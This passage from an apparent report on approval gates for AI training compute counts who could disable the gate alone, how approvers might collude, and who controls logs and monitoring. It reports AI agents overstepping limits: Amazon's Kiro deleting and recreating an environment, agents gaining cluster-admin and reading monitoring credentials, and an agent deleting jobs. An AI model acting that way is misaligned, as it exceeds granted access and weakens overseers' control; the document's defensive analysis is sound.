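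People noticed the May change quickly because Grok posts its answers in public, and by the next day it seemed to be working normally again. Even with thousands of public answers, outsiders couldn't easily tell what the change had caused. For example, Grok also questioned the Holocaust death toll, and The Decoder reported that xAI hadn't clarified whether the same edit was responsible. Nobody outside a lab would see a raised threshold on a training cluster, and an unapproved run would produce no strange public answers. The lab would need its own alarms to find such a change as quickly as X's users found the Grok one.

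### Amazon's coding agent and its operator's permissions

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, went down in one region in mainland China. In early 2026, the *Financial Times* linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, and GeekWire reported both accounts. The table adds details from Amazon's post and from Techzine's report of what employees said about approvals.

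| Point | Press account, citing employees | Amazon's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it opted to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error: a misconfigured role, which could have caused the same problem with any tool or by hand |
| Second person's approval | Normally required, but not in this case | Has since added "mandatory peer review for production access" |
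| Extent | A 13-hour interruption | An extremely limited event, affecting one service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Other outages | AI tools were involved in a second one | No second event affected AWS |

The *Financial Times* reported that Amazon had acknowledged a second incident, though not one that affected a customer-facing AWS service. An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

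The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests, because the employees described what Kiro did and Amazon explained why Kiro was able to do it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". Techzine reports that Amazon's AI tools get the same permissions as the person operating them, so Kiro would have had the extra permissions too. An agent with narrower permissions than the engineer's might have been unable to delete the environment. But Amazon is right that the engineer could have made the same mistake without Kiro.

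Amazon's explanation is the more troubling for an approval gate. If the company didn't expect the role to be so broad, a list of administrators based on roles' intended permissions would probably have left this engineer out. A lab should instead check what each account can actually do, including those its AI agents use.

Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts. That can prevent accidents, but the engineer who gave Kiro the task also answers the request, so no second person is involved.

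The peer review that Amazon added afterwards requires a second person. The Stack pointed out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer. It is also unclear whether the peer approves each change or, as in Anthropic's 2023 proposal, only the engineer's access.

### Amazon's later outages and the two-reviewer rule

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had several outages separate from the AWS incident, including one in which shoppers couldn't check out for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice that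 a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company said none of the incidents involved AI-written code, but acknowledged that its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have.

NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day rule that Amazon introduced after these outages. Engineers working on about 335 of the most important retail systems had to get two people to review their work before making a change. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called this "controlled friction". Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. The report and the denial could both be true, because the reported rule applied to all engineers on those systems, whether or not they used AI.

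The same documents attribute an outage on 5 March, which lost Amazon 6.3 million orders, to a change that went into production without the formal documentation and approval process. As at xAI, a process existed, but a change could still be made without it. A lab can check for the same weakness by asking an engineer to try to raise the gate's threshold by one processor without anyone's approval on an ordinary working day. The lab should tell the security team about the test in advance, but not the people who watch for alarms.

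## How many people could switch off the gate alone

No AI lab appears to have published how many people can change its scheduler's configuration, though OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have described some of their controls.

The same gap exists for other controls. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) described a typical lab using companies' safety frameworks and risk reports and the relevant laws, then checked whether each control had somebody in charge. Labs publish a fair amount about the tools that enforce rules, such as access controls, but much less about who writes the rules. The researchers found nobody named as responsible for access policy, or for pausing or restricting AI activity, though they note that labs may have such people without disclosing it.

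A company can disclose more without helping intruders much. The software company GitLab has a page in its public handbook, *Identity Architecture Boundaries*, that diagrams which teams administer which systems. It shows that administrators have a read-only role by default and need a second person's verification to take on a temporary one. GitLab still keeps some of its monitoring secret. An AI lab could publish a similar diagram with a number beside each team.

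### Counting people rather than permissions

To count the people who could switch off its approval gate alone, a lab should start by listing the changes that would do it. Someone could delete the policy, raise the threshold, exempt a namespace, replace the program that checks approvals, or build a second cluster without a gate. For each change, the lab then lists the rights that suffice and everyone who holds those rights or could grant them to themselves.

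Some changes require more than one right. For example, an engineer might need both permission to edit the repository and the power to waive its review. The lab counts only people who have both, because only they can make that change alone.

The count also includes people who can temporarily gain the rights to switch off the gate, unless software makes a colleague approve each use. An engineer who can activate an emergency role at any time counts even in weeks when they don't use it. Google Cloud, in a document about its own staff's access to customers' data, says that highly privileged employees who temporarily gain elevated permissions pose a higher insider risk.

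The lab then combines the lists and removes duplicates. If *A* and *B* are the groups of people who can use two routes, the number who can use at least one is |*A*| + |*B*| − |*A* ∩ *B*|, where the last term is the number of people in both groups. The lab has to match people rather than account names, because one engineer may have an everyday account, an administrator's account and a separate cloud login.

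### An invented example

This example uses a fictional lab with 200 engineers, which runs its own Kubernetes control plane on machines it rents from a cloud provider. Its approval gate depends on an ordinary admission policy, which engineers normally change through a reviewed repository. To keep the example short, we assume that resetting a colleague's login or restoring a backup already takes two people.

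| Route to changing the gate | People on the list | Not already counted | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster-admin | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Emergency rights for on-call work | 18 | 10 | 22 |
| Ownership of the cloud account | 5 | 3 | 25 |
| Power to waive repository review | 6 | 2 | 27 |
| Root on control-plane machines | 10 | 3 | 30 |

The lists have 51 entries in total but only 30 different people. Counting only the cluster-admins would have given 12.

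The software that deploys configuration also has a service account with cluster-admin. Six engineers who aren't on any of the lists can run their own programs under that account, which brings the total to 36. A review of people's roles would miss all six, because none of them has an administrator's role.

Suppose the lab moves the policy into protected files on the API server's disk, where no API request can delete it, and delivers those files through a two-person review that nobody can waive. Cluster-admin, emergency rights, repository ownership and the deployment account no longer let someone switch off the gate alone. People with root on the control plane can still edit the files, and the cloud account's owners can still take over the machines or build another cluster. The first group has 10 people and the second has 5, with 1 person in both, so 14 people can act alone.

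This takes 22 people off the list, and they can still do almost all of their usual repairs. The total of 14 depends on three assumptions: the files also protect the queue and the program that checks approvals, cluster-admins can't gain root on the control plane, and the 10 people with root include everyone who administers the tool that delivers the files.

Because the lists overlap, the benefit of removing a right depends on which other rights the lab has already dealt with. Before the change, taking the cloud account away from its five owners would have removed at most three names from the combined list, since the other two also had cluster-admin or emergency rights. After the change, it would remove four. A lab can use the combined list to find the change that would help most, instead of starting with whichever right sounds most powerful.

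The lab should also repeat the count, preferably daily and with software. Carlucci and colleagues warn that code review assesses individual changes and can miss their cumulative effect. If the total rises from 14 to 19 over a month in which every change passed review, the lab should find out why.

The count is a minimum because it covers only people whose rights let them switch off the gate. It doesn't include intruders, or employees who know of an unfixed flaw.

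### The fewest people who would have to collude

A lab also needs to know how few people it takes to switch off the gate. At the fictional lab, one person is enough, both before and after the lab protects the files. Cutting the list from 36 people to 14 makes it less likely that someone on it is willing to misuse their access, but any of the 14 could still do it alone.

To ensure that switching off the gate takes at least two people, the lab has to require a colleague's approval for every root login and every use of the cloud owners' powers. If any route lacks this requirement, one person can still switch off the gate alone, even if the lab has secured the others.

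Once switching off the gate takes at least two people, the lab can count the pairs who could collude. If any of the 14 can approve a request from any other, there are 14 × 13 ÷ 2 = 91 pairs. If the approver must be one of four people on the security team, none of whom hold these rights, there are 14 × 4 = 56. The reduction is modest, but each pair now includes people from two teams, who are less likely to share a manager or a reason to want the job to run. If only the security engineer on duty can approve, there are 14 possible pairs at any moment.

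The reviewed repository adds many more pairs. If any of the lab's 200 engineers can write a change and any other can approve it, 19,900 pairs could switch off the gate. Requiring approval from one of five named owners cuts this to 985. If both people have to be owners, only 10 pairs could do it. The lab could tighten the approval rule in an afternoon by changing the repository's settings.

These calculations assume that two approvals come from two people who are free to disagree. An administrator who can log in as a colleague could supply both approvals, and so could an engineer who controls an AI agent with its own account. An executive with authority over both people might be able to get both approvals by ordering them. The lab should count all accounts controlled by one person as one approver, and note which pairs of approvers have the same boss.

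Nobody should need a second approval to make the gate stricter. Carlucci and colleagues found that labs' public documents name somebody who can expand a model's deployment early, but nobody with the matching power to reduce it. A lab can avoid that imbalance by letting any one administrator lower the threshold or stop new jobs, and requiring two people to reverse the change. An administrator could abuse this to hold up other people's work, but colleagues would notice within hours.

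### Service accounts and AI agents

A service account isn't a person, so a headcount should replace it with everyone who can use it, including people who can log in as the account, change the program that runs under it, or tell that program what to do. This method works well for software that only follows its instructions.

Counting people works less well for AI agents, which can take steps that nobody asked for. In July 2026, AI agents gained cluster-admin on part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. A lab should therefore list agents separately, for example as "14 people and 2 agents", and also count the people who can direct them.

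Agents now have a good deal of access by design. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) says that by May 2026 the company routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, an idea it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier. The company credited this access with making its developers more productive. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic merges into its production codebases. Claude may well have written some of the changes to the company's cluster settings too.

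When an agent works for an administrator, the lab has to decide whose rights the agent uses. At Amazon, the agent used the engineer's. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that employees said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them. Giving an agent an engineer's rights doesn't increase the number of people who can switch off the gate alone, but it makes the log less informative. If the agent changes the threshold under the engineer's account, the log shows the engineer's name, even if the engineer never saw the command.

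An agent running without a human operator also has no one whose access rights it can borrow, so it needs its own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes the company using Claude Opus 4.6 for model training and security work, both with and without a human operator.

The alternative is to give each agent its own identity. The lab can then tell the agent's actions from the engineer's in the log, and can give the agent fewer rights than the engineer has. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Frontier gives AI agents employee-like identities, shared context, and enterprise permissions* describes a product that gives companies' agents their own identities. OpenAI also lists agent identity among the measures it uses to run persistent agents itself.

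An agent can be a problem if it has more rights than the people who use it. Suppose the fictional lab gave an agent cluster-admin and let all 200 engineers send it requests. Before the lab protected the policy files, any engineer might have been able to get the agent to raise the threshold, so the count would have risen from 36 to 200. The agent might refuse, but a lab shouldn't treat an AI model's judgement as a second approval. With the files protected, the count would stay at 14, because cluster-admin would no longer be enough.

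A safer rule is to allow an action only if both the agent and the person who requested it have the necessary rights. A researcher then can't use the agent to do an administrator's work, and an administrator's agent doesn't automatically get all of the administrator's rights. For agents without an operator, the simplest rule is to give them no rights over the gate.

### Who keeps the log

An investigator can use a log to identify the person who opened the gate only if that person couldn't edit it. Otherwise, they could delete the entry or replace it with one that names a colleague. Even if nobody tampered with the log, the investigator can't rely on it to clear anyone if they know the suspects could have edited it.

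The lab can compare the list of people who can open the gate alone with the list of people who can alter its log. Anyone on both lists can open the gate and erase the evidence.

Suppose the fictional lab keeps the log in the same cloud account as the cluster, so all five account owners can delete it. Suppose also that two more people with root on the control plane administer the log server. Then 7 of the 14 people could open the gate and remove the record. If the lab moves the log to a separate account that only the security team controls, that number drops to zero. The 10 people with root could still stop new entries from leaving their machines, so another system should raise an alarm when entries stop arriving.

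The people who keep the log should also be different from the people who approve root logins. If the same four security engineers do both, one of them and one administrator could open the gate and hide that they had done so. With separate groups, this would take three people.

Credentials for the monitoring system need the same protection as the log. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents in the July incident could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in OpenAI's security monitoring tool. If a lab stores such credentials on the cluster the tool monitors, anyone who takes over the cluster may also be able to interfere with the monitoring.

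A log also has to cover the right activity. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of that name, describes an agent that deleted jobs after an employee gave it an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic wasn't logging that employee's AI use. The commentary also notes that the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment risk rating all happened where the company monitored only a 0.2% sample of activity. Changes to an approval gate are rare enough for a lab to review every one.

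### The cases compared

The table shows who could make an important change in each system and what would have limited them. For each company incident, "the right" means the ability to make the change that caused it.

| Case | Who holds the right | Second person before the change | Review after the change | Who keeps the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes, ordinary policy | Cluster-admins and anyone who can use their rights | Not built in | Audit log, if the lab enables it | Control-plane administrators, unless the lab sends it elsewhere |
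| Slurm | Operators, Admins, and people with root or the database password | Not built in | Transaction record, which omits edits to files | Administrators of the SQL database |
| OpenAI's research clusters, 2024 | Not published | Required to merge configuration and to access sensitive resources | Pipelines restored the expected settings | Not published |
| Google's Borg | Owners of each service; groups that use the Tool Proxy | Required outside emergencies | Security team learns of each use of the emergency flag | Not published |
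| Anthropic, 2025 | Not published | Required for access to weights; extra reviews for some code | Central monitoring; wider records planned for January 2027 | Not published |
| San Francisco's network, 2008 | One engineer | Not required | Engineers had to record their changes | The engineers themselves |
| ByteDance's training jobs, 2024 | An intern, through shared resources | Not published | Not published | Not published |
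| xAI's prompt for Grok, 2025 | Not published | Required, but someone avoided it | Users noticed the change | Not published |
| AWS Cost Explorer, 2025 | An engineer with an unexpectedly broad role | Not required, according to employees | Amazon's standard review of errors | Not published |

In Kubernetes and Slurm, anyone with permission to switch off the gate can do so alone unless the lab adds an outside control. Google has published the strongest rules for a second approval, but apparently still lets one developer use the emergency flag. Under OpenAI's merge rule and Anthropic's two-party control, dozens of people or nobody might be able to act alone, depending on exceptions that neither company has disclosed.

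The companies publish most about second approvals and almost nothing about who keeps the logs. The omission is strange, because learning that the security team keeps the log and the cluster's engineers can't edit it wouldn't help an intruder much, but it would tell outsiders whether they could trust a review after the fact.

### Lockouts, friends and getting caught

A lab should reduce the number of people who can switch off the gate alone without reducing the number who can help do it, for example by requiring any two of five owners to agree. Relying on a single administrator could leave the lab unable to repair its own cluster. San Francisco had only one person who could administer its network, and his refusal to share the passwords locked the city out for 12 days.

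The lab can estimate how often such a rule would cause delays. Suppose each owner answers an urgent call 80% of the time, independently of the others. With two owners, both answer only 64% of the time. With three, at least two answer about 90% of the time, and with five, more than 99%. These figures would be lower during a company retreat or a public holiday, when several owners might be away at once, so it helps to have owners in different places.

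A more serious objection is that engineers who can choose their second approver need only one friend willing to approve the change. The lab can have software pick the approver at random. If an engineer has one such friend among ten approvers, the first request has a 10% chance of reaching that friend, and the other nine might report it. The engineer could cancel the request and try again, so the lab should record cancelled and refused requests and send them to the security team.

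Random selection doesn't help if most of the approvers want the job to run. This could easily happen near the end of a race with another lab, when a whole team believes the pause is a mistake. At least one required approver should therefore come from outside the part of the company that builds models.

Another fair objection is that someone with the right to open the gate may not be able to do so unnoticed. All 14 people at the fictional lab could open it, but if the log is secure, every one of them would expect to be caught. This matters a great deal for a long training run. If an insider starts a two-month run on 5,000 processors at 9 pm and the security team stops it at 9 am, the insider will have risked their career for 60,000 processor-hours, less than 1% of the 7.2 million the run needed.

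Detection is much less useful for jobs that finish quickly. A fine-tuning job large enough to need approval might finish by morning, and the person who started it could already have used the resulting model. A lab mainly worried about such jobs needs the second approval beforehand.

Someone also has to act on the alarm. Axios reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June 2026, more than three weeks before the agents gained cluster-admin, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts about its models' behaviour, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

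A lab could apply the same deadline to its approval gate. If nobody could match a change to an approved request within 30 minutes, the security team would restore the old settings and pause every large job that started after the change. Training jobs normally save their progress at regular intervals, so the lab would lose only a few hours of work to a false alarm.
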